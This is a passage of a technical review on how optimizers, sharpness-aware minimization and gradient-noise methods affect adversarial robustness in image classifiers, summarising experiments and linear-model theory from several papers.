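Zhang, He and colleagues tested this on a PreActResNet-18 in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024). The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255, about a quarter of the usual 0.5.

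| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| AT, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| AT, ℓ2 limit of 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but it remained far behind AT even against this weak attack. On CIFAR-10, the better AT network led it by 33 points. SAM's gains over SGD were smaller on other architectures, at 2.4 points for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer. Two tables give 47.8% and 57.8% for what appears to be the same SAM network with ρ = 0.3, so that published result is unreliable.

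Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for AT when clean accuracy matters most, but their results for milder AT weaken the case. On CIFAR-100, AT with an ℓ2 limit of 16/255 reached 74.3% clean accuracy and 57.9% under attack, while SAM with ρ = 0.5 reached 77.8% and 30.1%. Mild AT had nearly twice the robust accuracy with 3.5 points less clean accuracy, although it required much more computation to train.

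They also analysed a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak ones of average strength η. AT with radius ε multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), so a radius of η/2 doubles it. SAM multiplies it by roughly 1 + 2ρ²/3, which is an increase of less than 1% for ρ = 0.1. This is consistent with the experiments, in which SAM worked in the same direction as AT but much more weakly.

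SGD's lead over Adam in the table resembles the differences that Ma and colleagues found in standard training. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how flat the two networks were, so the lead is not evidence about flatness. Both optimizers also used a weight decay of 0.0005 at very different learning rates, which creates the same problem of unequal shrinkage as in AT.

### The dispute over flatness as a cause

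Recent work has questioned whether flatness measures robustness at all. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the sharpness of the last layer on a single image:

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is its input feature vector, and pⱼ is the probability the network assigns to class j. The sum is 0.5 when two classes are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. Sharpness therefore falls as confidence rises, whether the answer is right or wrong.

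To test the effect, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by constants between 0.25 and 50 after training. Large constants made the loss almost flat around each image, but it jumped suddenly farther along an attack's path. The scaling doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so robust accuracy against any fixed set of perturbations stays the same. Croce and Hein found that inflating the output scores, which also leaves decisions unchanged, could make PGD fail.

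Under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, sharpness rose as the image approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero on the other side, where the network misclassified the image with high confidence. Walter and colleagues concluded that flatness can protect a network only within a small region around each image. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees, noting that a classifier needs non-zero gradients at its decision boundaries to tell classes apart. These experiments suggest that differences in confidence could account for part of the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found for robust loss in AT, but they do not refute it, because they used standard training and measured the clean loss.

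In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) disputed even the guarantee of local protection. Walter and colleagues had assumed that the gradient vanishes at a minimum, so that only the curvature controls the loss. But training brings only the average gradient to zero, and the gradients for individual examples can remain nonzero. Suppose three training examples have the same input, but two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, at which point the three nonzero gradients cancel. In Opazo's version of this example, a 1% change in the input raised the loss more than 210 times as much as the proposed bound allowed.

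The omitted gradient term also matters in real networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 residual networks by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Opazo's corrected bound includes both terms, so a flat loss alone cannot guarantee robustness, even for small changes.

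Opazo also found a reparameterization that scaling by layer does not remove. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the output scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With two classes, one feature and weights of 1 and −1, adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9. The squared length of the weights rises from 2 to 202, so the calculated sharpness becomes 101 times as large for the same classifier. The shift would also inflate the measures of Stutz and colleagues, because longer weights permit larger perturbations. To correct for the shift, Opazo subtracts the average weight vector before calculating sharpness.

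This shift could bias comparisons between optimizers. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the different classes' weights always sum to zero, so SGD never adds a common vector to them. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so its updates can have a nonzero sum. If the gradients for three classes are 2, −1 and −1, sign descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which raises their average. An Adam-trained network could therefore look sharper on a flatness measure than an equivalent one trained with SGD. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, Adam's network measured flatter despite this possible bias.

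Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalization and robustness. They argue that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn, because a tighter decision boundary can require a sharper minimum. Their weight decay result conflicts with that of Stutz and colleagues, who saw weight decay cause flattening in AT, although the two studies examined different kinds of training.

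In Stutz and colleagues' data, flatter networks were not always more robust. Training in batches of eight produced a network that was sharper than the baseline on both measures but more robust at the last checkpoint. Among eight early-stopped networks from a public benchmark, the one with the worst average-case flatness (0.70) was the most robust, with 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The flattest (0.08) reached 54.2%. These networks differed in architecture and training data, and the most robust one was trained with extra images.

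Stutz and colleagues reply that successful methods need at least some flatness, on one measure or the other, and that the benchmark networks were both flatter and more robust than most of their own. This is a weaker claim than saying that the flatter of two networks will be more robust. According to Wu and colleagues, flatness helps only when robustness on the training images is high. This condition also explains why Adam's flat network could be less robust than SGD's best checkpoint. But on that account, Adam does worse because it fits the training images poorly, and a difference in flatness isn't needed to explain SGD's lead.

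## 2021 to 2024: which solution each optimizer prefers

Implicit bias might explain SGD's lead if flatness does not. In a linear model, each optimizer keeps a particular norm of the weights small, and that norm determines which attacks the model resists best, as in Khoury's linear problem. From 2021, researchers stated the general rule, extended it to adversarial training and tested how far it holds in deep networks.

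### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the sign of the score. If the label y is +1 or −1, the prediction is correct when y(w·x) is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most that an attacker can achieve with a perturbation of size 1 is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of w·δ

Khoury's linear problem included two cases. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute weights, because an ℓ∞ attack changes every feature at once. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, because an ℓ1 attack concentrates on that weight's feature. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

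A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower y(w·x) by at most ε‖w‖*. The prediction flips once this equals the original score, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is

radius = y(w·x) / ‖w‖*

Doubling all the weights doubles both the score and the dual norm, which leaves the radius unchanged. We can therefore scale any classifier that fits the training data so that its lowest score y(w·x) on a training example is 1. The most robust classifier is then the one with the smallest dual norm.

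### Three optimizers and the attacks they resist

In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined this fact with an earlier theorem about steepest descent. Steepest descent is gradient descent under the ℓ2 norm, sign descent under the ℓ∞ norm, and coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, under the ℓ1 norm. With an exponential loss and data that a linear model can separate, the weights grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the smallest norm, measured in the norm that defines the optimizer.

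Without adversarial training, gradient descent reaches the classifier most robust to ℓ2 attacks, sign descent the one most robust to ℓ1 attacks, and coordinate descent the one most robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

Take two training examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Both require 2w₁ + w₂ to be at least 1. As in the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent moves them in the ratio 2 to 1 from a start at zero, and sign descent moves both equally. Coordinate descent moves only the first. After scaling, the three solutions are as follows:

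| Optimizer | Weights | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, does worst against ℓ∞ attacks and best against ℓ1 attacks. This agrees with the lower scores of Adam and AdamW in comparisons of optimizers for adversarial training, most of which use ℓ∞ attacks. It also implies the ranking should reverse under ℓ1 attacks. But the theorem establishes only which optimizer is best for each attack, and the order of the other two can depend on the data.

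Faghri and colleagues confirmed the three pairings on synthetic data with more features than examples. The gaps between optimizers widened as the number of features rose. This makes sense because the norms can differ more in higher dimensions. With d features, the ℓ1 norm of a weight vector can be anywhere from one to √d times its ℓ2 norm.

The guarantee covers perturbations of the training examples but not of new ones. It assumes that training runs until the direction of the weights settles and that the classifier has no constant term, though most classifiers have one.

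Two further results in the paper limit how much the optimizer matters. First, a small explicit penalty on a norm of the weights leads to the classifier with the smallest such norm, whichever optimizer minimizes the penalized loss, so explicit regularization can replace the implicit bias. Second, the architecture can change the bias even when the optimizer stays the same. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, which can still compute only linear functions, gradient descent keeps the ℓ1 norm of the weights' Fourier coefficients small. This gives the best robustness to perturbations with a limited amplitude at every frequency, rather than to ℓ2 perturbations.

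### How the bias acts inside adversarial training

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, asked what remains of these differences when the training itself is adversarial. For a linear model with an exponential loss, the inner attack has an exact solution, and the AT loss is

Σᵢ exp( −yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖* )

They proved that steepest descent with very small steps approaches the direction of the classifier with the smallest norm of the optimizer's own kind, among those that score at least 1 on every perturbed training example. An equivalent problem is

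minimize ‖w‖ + λ‖w‖* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Here ‖w‖ is the optimizer's norm, ‖w‖* is the dual of the attack's norm, and λ grows with ε. AT therefore adds a bias towards robustness against the training attack but does not remove the optimizer's own bias.

The apparent contradiction with Khoury's theorem that the optimizer almost never matters in linear AT comes from the choice of loss. Khoury used squared error, for which the AT loss has a single minimum at finite weights. The later theorem uses the exponential loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and can do so along many directions. The cross-entropy loss used in practice for classification has the same property, so the later theorem is closer to practice in this respect.

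In the two-point example, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the constraint for each point to (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂ ≥ 1, as long as both weights are positive. The table gives the ℓ∞ radius of the resulting classifier.

| ε in training | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Above 1, below 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

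As ε rises towards 1, the second feature becomes less useful and gradient descent gives it less weight. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient, so it keeps the two weights equal as long as the second feature helps at all. Sign descent's disadvantage relative to gradient descent grows from 0.17 to more than 0.4. Once ε exceeds 1, the attack can reverse the second feature, and every optimizer drops it.

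Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the differences vanish at the largest ε for which some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right. At that limit, any classifier that succeeds is optimal for every norm. In their simulations, coordinate descent's advantage over gradient descent on new data grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of that limit, then shrank at larger values. In the two-point example, by contrast, coordinate descent's lead in radius only shrinks as ε rises.

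### When the bias harms robustness on new data

A larger radius on training examples does not guarantee higher robust accuracy on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore bounded the robust error on new data for classifiers with a limited norm. For ℓ∞ attacks and m training examples, the bound contains a term of the form ε · F / (2√m), where F depends on the norm and the true labeling rule.

Suppose there are 512 features, and the true rule gives four of them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. F is 4 with a limit on the ℓ1 norm, which corresponds to coordinate descent, and √(4 × 512), or about 45, with a limit on the ℓ2 norm, which corresponds to gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues worked out only these two cases, but their general formula gives 512 for the ℓ∞ norm, which corresponds to sign descent. If the true rule instead uses all 512 features equally, F is 512 in all three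 cases. The choice of optimizer should therefore matter most when a few features determine the label.

The rest of the bound does not depend on ε. It favours gradient descent when the true rule uses many features but each input contains only a few, so gradient descent may then remain the better choice even under ℓ∞ attack.

The simulations partly matched the bound. When both the rule and the inputs used all the features, the bound implied little difference between coordinate descent and gradient descent in AT. The two generalized about equally well in standard training, but in AT with few training examples, the drop in robust accuracy from training to test data was more than 20 points larger for gradient descent.

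Changing the architecture removed much of this disadvantage. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight with a difference of two squares, w = u₊² − u₋², and trained the u values by gradient descent. The model can still represent every linear classifier, but a small ℓ2 norm of u corresponds to a small ℓ1 norm of w, so gradient descent now behaves much like coordinate descent. In the two-point example, it would approach (0.5, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2).

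### Two neural networks with opposite results

The paper also compares full gradient descent with sign descent in neural networks, using ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST handwritten digits. The inner attack is ten-step PGD.

In a network with one hidden layer, trained to tell 2s from 7s, gradient descent and sign descent generalized about equally well under standard training. Under AT with ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.1 points higher on average over three runs. Only gradient descent showed robust overfitting.

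A convolutional network trained on all ten digits was more robust when trained with gradient descent than with sign descent. The gap grew as ε rose and as the number of training images fell.

Under the linear theory, gradient descent should do better in both networks, so the result for the shallow network is evidence against applying the theory directly. The result for the convolutional network agrees with the usual advantage of SGD over Adam in AT. But sign descent diverged on the convolutional network at higher learning rates, so Tsilivis and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for it and 0.1 for gradient descent. They do not report a full search, and they measured robustness only with PGD.

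The growing gap in the convolutional network may be compatible with the proof that the bias fades at large ε. The proof concerns the largest ε at which a linear model can still fit all the perturbed data, and the gap can grow at smaller values. A neural network can fit data under much stronger attacks than a linear model, so the experiments may never have come near the corresponding limit.

### SGD and Adam without adversarial training

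Ma and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets under standard training. They used small convolutional networks for the two simplest datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for the others. For each optimizer, they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the one with the best clean validation accuracy. The main runs omitted SGD momentum, batch normalization and weight decay.

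The table gives averages over three runs, in the order SGD / Adam / RMSProp. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Caltech101 and Imagenette contain larger photographs of objects.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 0.07 | 71.9 / 52.9 / 50.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 0.03 | 22.3 / 5.3 / 16.3 |
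| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 1/255 | 53.9 / 50.6 / 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | 1/255 | 18.8 / 14.4 / 17.9 |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 1/255 | 80.7 / 78.9 / 76.9 |
| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | 1/255 | 48.3 / 45.5 / 14.8 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 1/255 | 47.2 / 39.4 / 38.4 |

Clean accuracy differed by at most three points, and SGD was usually slightly behind. Under attack, SGD was the most accurate on every dataset. It was also the most accurate under ℓ2 attacks and random noise, except for a few of the weakest perturbations. The gaps were largest under noise. With moderate Gaussian noise on Imagenette, the SGD network kept 67% accuracy and the other two kept less than 30%.

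The pattern held under several changes. With batch normalization, SGD's lead over Adam on CIFAR-10 grew from 3 points to 11 at the same ℓ∞ limit. Momentum made little difference. SGD also led on recordings of spoken words. It led on a pretrained vision transformer when the optimizers trained only the final layers, although that model had almost no adversarial robustness with any optimizer.

Unequal weight decay cannot explain these gaps, because the runs used none. This is an advantage over the AT comparison by Pang and colleagues, in which AdamW effectively lost its weight decay. The learning rates may still contribute, because tuning for clean accuracy does not favor the more robust of two rates that do equally well on unaltered images. Khoury, who chose learning rates for robustness rather than clean accuracy, found no consistent ranking of the optimizers under standard training, and SGD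 came last on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack.

The networks were also only slightly robust. The perturbation limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual limit for AT on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 all three CIFAR-10 networks fell below 1% accuracy.

### Irrelevant frequencies

Ma and colleagues explain the difference by the frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of cosine patterns, from broad gradients of brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Ma and colleagues trained networks on images with more than half of the patterns deleted, either the weakest or the highest-frequency ones. The networks still classified the original test images well, so the deleted patterns were largely irrelevant to the task.

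A network can respond to irrelevant patterns without losing clean accuracy, as long as the patterns stay faint. To test for this, Ma and colleagues added random noise to the test images in one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in the higher bands had little effect on networks trained with SGD but often did much more damage to those trained with Adam or RMSProp. On CIFAR-100, the damage was especially large in the middle and upper-middle bands.

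A linear model with three inputs shows how this can happen. Its inputs combine three patterns:

- a constant, (1, 1, 1);
- a slope, (1, 0, −1);
- a zigzag, (1, −2, 1), which never occurs in the data.

Since the zigzag never occurs in the data, the weights can contain any amount of it without changing predictions on clean data, but it increases the weight norm ‖w‖. For a model that fits the data exactly, the average loss under an ℓ2 attack of size ε is ε²‖w‖²/2, so the most robust fit contains no zigzag.

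Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −1), the sum of the constant and twice the slope. Its inner product with the zigzag is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so gradient descent does not change the zigzag component of the weights. Sign descent moves along (1, 1, −1), whose inner product with the zigzag is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. Giving every entry the same size has therefore added a zigzag component that the gradient did not have. The data never contain the zigzag, so removing this component later would not reduce the clean loss.

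Ma and colleagues showed that, with small starting weights and most of the energy in the constant pattern, sign descent always ends with a higher loss under attack than gradient descent. In their simulation the difference was about 15%, and Adam followed a similar path to sign descent. Gradient descent does not reach the most robust solution either, because any zigzag in the starting weights remains. The mechanism is plausible, but a 15% difference in three dimensions does not establish that it explains the much larger gaps in deep networks.

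### Lipschitz constants

For deep networks, Ma and colleagues replaced the norm of the weights with the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is impractical, so they multiplied the constants of the individual layers, which gives an upper bound. The bound was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. On MNIST it was 3.8 for SGD, 5.8 for Adam and 6.2 for RMSProp. On Caltech101 it was 18.5, 26.2 and 45.8, respectively.

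The sizes of the differences match less well. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for SGD and Adam were 40.4 and 41.9, less than 4% apart, yet average top-five accuracy over noise and attacks was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam.

A product of layer constants can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Even the true constant would not determine robustness by itself, because the distance to the boundary also depends on the score, as in the linear case. If the correct class leads by a margin of s, and this margin changes by at most K per unit of perturbation, no perturbation smaller than s/K can change the prediction. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles both s and K and changes no decision. A fair comparison would therefore divide the margins by the Lipschitz constants, which Ma and colleagues do not report.

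### What carries over to adversarial training

The explanation based on irrelevant frequencies requires that weight on an unused pattern not raise the loss. This is true in standard training but not in AT, where the inner attack adds the pattern to the images whenever the network responds to it, so the response raises the loss. In the three-input model, the AT loss includes a penalty on the length of the weight vector, and both gradient descent and sign descent would start to remove the zigzag.

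The freedom returns for perturbations outside the threat model, because training against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 does not directly penalize sensitivity to larger changes or to changes concentrated on a few pixels. It may also persist if training stops early or if PGD misses the most harmful perturbations. Ma and colleagues did not train with AT, so their experiments do not test any of this directly.

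Their results show that the optimizer can affect robustness when weight decay is absent and clean accuracy is nearly equal. For adversarial training itself, the closest theoretical support is a theorem from Tsilivis and colleagues, which shows that in linear models the optimizer's bias persists up to fairly strong attacks. Their two MNIST networks show that whether this bias helps or hurts a deep network depends on the architecture.

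### The implicit bias of Adam in deep networks

Later work established which norms optimizers keep small in deep networks, but only for norms of the parameters. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) studied steepest descent in homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property, and the power L equals their depth. The margin is the network's lowest score on the training data divided by the optimizer's own norm of the weights, raised to the power L. Once the network fits its training data, the margin starts to rise. Training then moves toward a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, though the margin there may not be the largest possible.

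In a linear model, each weight multiplies one input feature, so a small weight norm directly limits the effect of a perturbation. In a deep network, the effect of a middle-layer weight on the output depends on the other layers, so a small ℓ∞ norm over millions of parameters does not imply robustness to ℓ1 perturbations of the image or vulnerability to ℓ∞ ones.

Even the parameter norm depends on details of training for Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, as sign descent does, if the learning rate falls fast enough and the small constant c in the denominator is zero. Earlier analyses kept c and found an ℓ2 bias, because the gradients eventually become so small that c dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Baek and colleagues (2026) found that Adam can have a different bias with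 small batches, even in linear models.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, then showed that the result for Adam does not extend to common learning-rate schedules. They considered learning rates proportional to t^α, where t is the step number:

| Schedule | For a three-layer network | Bias of Adam (with c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | α < −0.67 | Largest ℓ∞ margin |
| α between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2 | α from −0.67 to −0.17 | Largest ℓ∞ margin, under an extra condition on the gradients |
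| α > 1/L − 1/2 | α > −0.17, including a constant rate | A weighted ℓ2 margin that differs from run to run |

The last row follows from a limit on how fast Adam's average of squared gradients, v, can shrink. After each step, v is at least β₂ times its previous value. When the learning rate stays high, the gradients of a deep network eventually shrink slightly faster than √v can, so v continues to depend on earlier gradients. The weights' relative step sizes then stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step size for each weight. These step sizes depend on the starting point and early training. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no single norm describes the outcome of every run.

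They tested this on three-layer networks that classified 1,024 MNIST digits as even or odd. Decaying the learning rate fastest produced the largest ℓ∞ margin, while a constant rate produced a small margin that kept falling. With c at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the schedules ranked in the same order, although the ℓ2 margin rose late in training.

This weakens the argument from sign descent to Adam. Pang and colleagues held the learning rate constant for 100 of 110 epochs, a schedule closer to the last row of the table than to the first. The theorems also describe training as the loss approaches zero, and AT on CIFAR-10 often stops long before that. For instance, the Adam network of Stutz and colleagues never came close to fitting its perturbed training images, so its weaker robustness is very unlikely to come from a bias that takes hold only after a network fits all its data.

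AdamW also has an explicit bias. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that if training converges, AdamW reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest absolute weight. The update rule suggests that this limit is about 1/λ, because a steady gradient moves a weight by about η per step while decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|, and the two balance when |w| is near 1/λ.

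With the decay of 0.0005 in Pang and colleagues' recipe, AdamW's limit on each weight would be 2,000, far too high to constrain an ordinary network. A decay of 5, which would match SGD's rate of shrinkage in that recipe, would lower the limit to about 0.2. SGD's decay penalizes the ℓ2 norm instead, so the two optimizers would restrict the weights differently even with equal shrinkage. Stronger decay therefore may not improve robustness as much in AdamW as it did in SGD.

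## 2022 to 2026: gradient noise, momentum and learning rate

Much of the theory of implicit bias assumes that every update uses the gradient of the whole training set. In practice, each update uses a small batch, whose gradient differs from the full gradient by chance. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, argued that AT makes this noise worse and that SGD with momentum, the usual outer optimizer, handles it poorly. They compared momentum SGD with several ways of limiting large gradients, but not with Adam, so their paper gives no reason to prefer momentum SGD to adaptive methods.

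### Gradient variance in adversarial training

Dabouei and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss for individual examples and tracked its average length and its variance,

σ² = E ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and ḡ is the average over the data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network, VGG-8, on SVHN. Both quantities were higher in AT than in standard training. When the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75, both dropped sharply in standard training, as one would expect of a network settling into a minimum. In AT, the average length grew and the variance rose steeply.

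They also repeated AT on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ limits and averaged the measurements over all epochs. A limit of zero is standard training.

| Limit (in 255ths) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient length | 4.25 | 5.10 | 6.09 | 7.73 | 10.04 | 14.21 |
| Gradient variance | 118.1 | 118.7 | 121.8 | 141.7 | 185.2 | 253.5 |

At the usual limit of 8/255, gradients were 2.4 times as long as in standard training and their variance was 1.6 times as high.

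Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the batch size. With batches of 128, the noise in each SGD step has a typical length of √(185.2/128), or 1.2, compared with 0.96 in standard training. When the gradients of individual examples point in conflicting directions, a step along their average lowers the loss on only some of the examples. Existing proofs for SGD with momentum on smooth losses give a convergence bound that grows in proportion to σ².

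The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because variance depends on the scale of the gradients. Multiplying the loss by ten would make the variance a hundred times as high, but a learning rate one tenth as large would cancel the effect. Relative to the average gradient length, the standard deviation falls from 2.6 in standard training to 1.4 at 8/255. A convergence bound also concerns how well an optimizer minimizes the training loss, which is not the main difficulty in AT. Stutz and colleagues' SGD baseline reached 89% robust accuracy on its training images but failed on new ones.

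### ENGM

To limit the noise, Dabouei and colleagues proposed example-normalized gradient descent with momentum (ENGM). It shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold α before averaging over the batch of B examples:

m ← μm + (1/B) Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ, with wᵢ = min(α/‖gᵢ‖, 1)

The weights then change by −ηm, as in ordinary momentum SGD. With α = 5, the value chosen for ResNet-18, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 5 and one of length 3 is unchanged. Ordinary gradient clipping instead limits the length of the batch average, so a single example can still determine the average's direction.

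They proved that the limit keeps the variance below 4α², which is 100 for α = 5. They also proved that, for a smooth average loss, ENGM has a convergence bound proportional to α that does not depend on σ². In their experiments, very small values of α lowered both clean and robust accuracy, much as a tiny learning rate would, even though a smaller α gives a tighter bound.

Limiting individual gradients can also change the direction of the update. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −5 with respect to one weight. Their average is −0.5, but with α = 1 it becomes +0.5, so SGD and ENGM move the weight in opposite directions. Because ENGM gives less influence to the examples with the largest gradients, it no longer strictly minimizes the average loss.

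The exact method is slow because it needs a separate backpropagation for every example. Dabouei and colleagues found that the length of an example's gradient with respect to the weights is roughly a linear function of its length with respect to the image, which one backpropagation gives for the whole batch. A-ENGM estimates this linear function afresh at intervals, such as every 50 updates, while N-ENGM simply treats the two lengths as proportional. (The printed formula for the approximate weights has a maximum where the method requires a minimum.)

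The table shows AT results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. SNGM rescales each batch gradient to length 1, and F-ENGM gives the gradients of all examples the same length.

| Outer optimizer | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 84.7% | 50.9% | 44.2% | 46.8% | 0.60 |
| With batch clipping | 84.0% | 51.9% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 0.61 |
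| SNGM | 83.7% | 52.0% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 0.63 |
| F-ENGM | 82.9% | 50.1% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 5.05 |
| N-ENGM | 84.4% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 48.1% | 0.75 |
| A-ENGM | 83.6% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 0.83 |
| ENGM | 83.4% | 53.0% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 5.06 |

ENGM gained 2.5 points under AutoAttack but took more than eight times as long per update. N-ENGM kept about half the gain while adding 25% to the time, and simple clipping gained 0.8 points with almost no added time. ENGM also reduced robust overfitting, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports a fall of 3.9% from the best checkpoint to the last, which would put the last at about 51.0%, but its table lists 52.8%.

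ENGM improved accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points on average across three datasets when used with plain AT, TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation and another AT method. On a WRN-34-10 trained with weight perturbation, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.5%, so limiting large gradients has a benefit beyond that of flattening the loss. The baseline for plain AT may be slightly weak, however. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% on a ResNet-18 using ordinary momentum SGD with a different schedule, only 0.7 points below ENGM.

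### Whether variance is the cause

ENGM's advantage over SGD grew with the strength of the attack used in training, as the variance explanation predicts. Dabouei and colleagues measured robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary that an attack could find. In standard training, SGD scored slightly higher, at 0.33 to ENGM's 0.30. With training attacks of size 8/255, ENGM scored 1.35 and SGD 1.15. At 10/255, ENGM scored 1.49 and SGD 1.24.

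F-ENGM gives all gradients the same length, which also limits their variance, yet it produced no more robustness than ordinary SGD. Unlike ENGM, F-ENGM can lengthen the small gradients of examples that the network already classifies well. ENGM's benefit may therefore come more from reducing the influence of the hardest examples, which a network might otherwise memorize, than from low variance.

This would fit their finding that ENGM is much less sensitive to weight decay than SGD is. They suggest that strong decay helps SGD by stopping examples with large gradients from dominating, which ENGM does directly, but they left this idea for later work. If it is right, part of the decay effect that Pang and colleagues measured comes from how SGD treats hard examples.

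None of this explains why Adam usually reaches lower robust accuracy than SGD. Adam's rescaling makes it less sensitive than SGD to a sudden rise in gradient length, which should help in adversarial training if the variance explanation is right. However, Adam normalizes only after averaging over the batch, so one hard example can still dominate the direction of a step. Limiting the length of each example's gradient before averaging would test whether this matters.

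### Plain SGD and SGD with momentum

Most adversarial training recipes use a momentum of 0.9 without comparing it with zero. A momentum of 0.9 can make steps up to ten times as large, so comparing SGD with and without momentum at the same learning rate is misleading.

Khoury avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate for each method. In the four AT comparisons, plain SGD and momentum each scored higher twice, and the differences, at most 0.02, could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues compared only forms of momentum, and Nesterov momentum made almost no difference.

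*Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble* (Wang, 2021) reports a much larger difference. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, networks trained with plain SGD kept about 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 20% for those trained with ordinary or Nesterov momentum. But Wang trained these networks only on unaltered images, not with adversarial training, although the paper in places describes its method as a new form of it.

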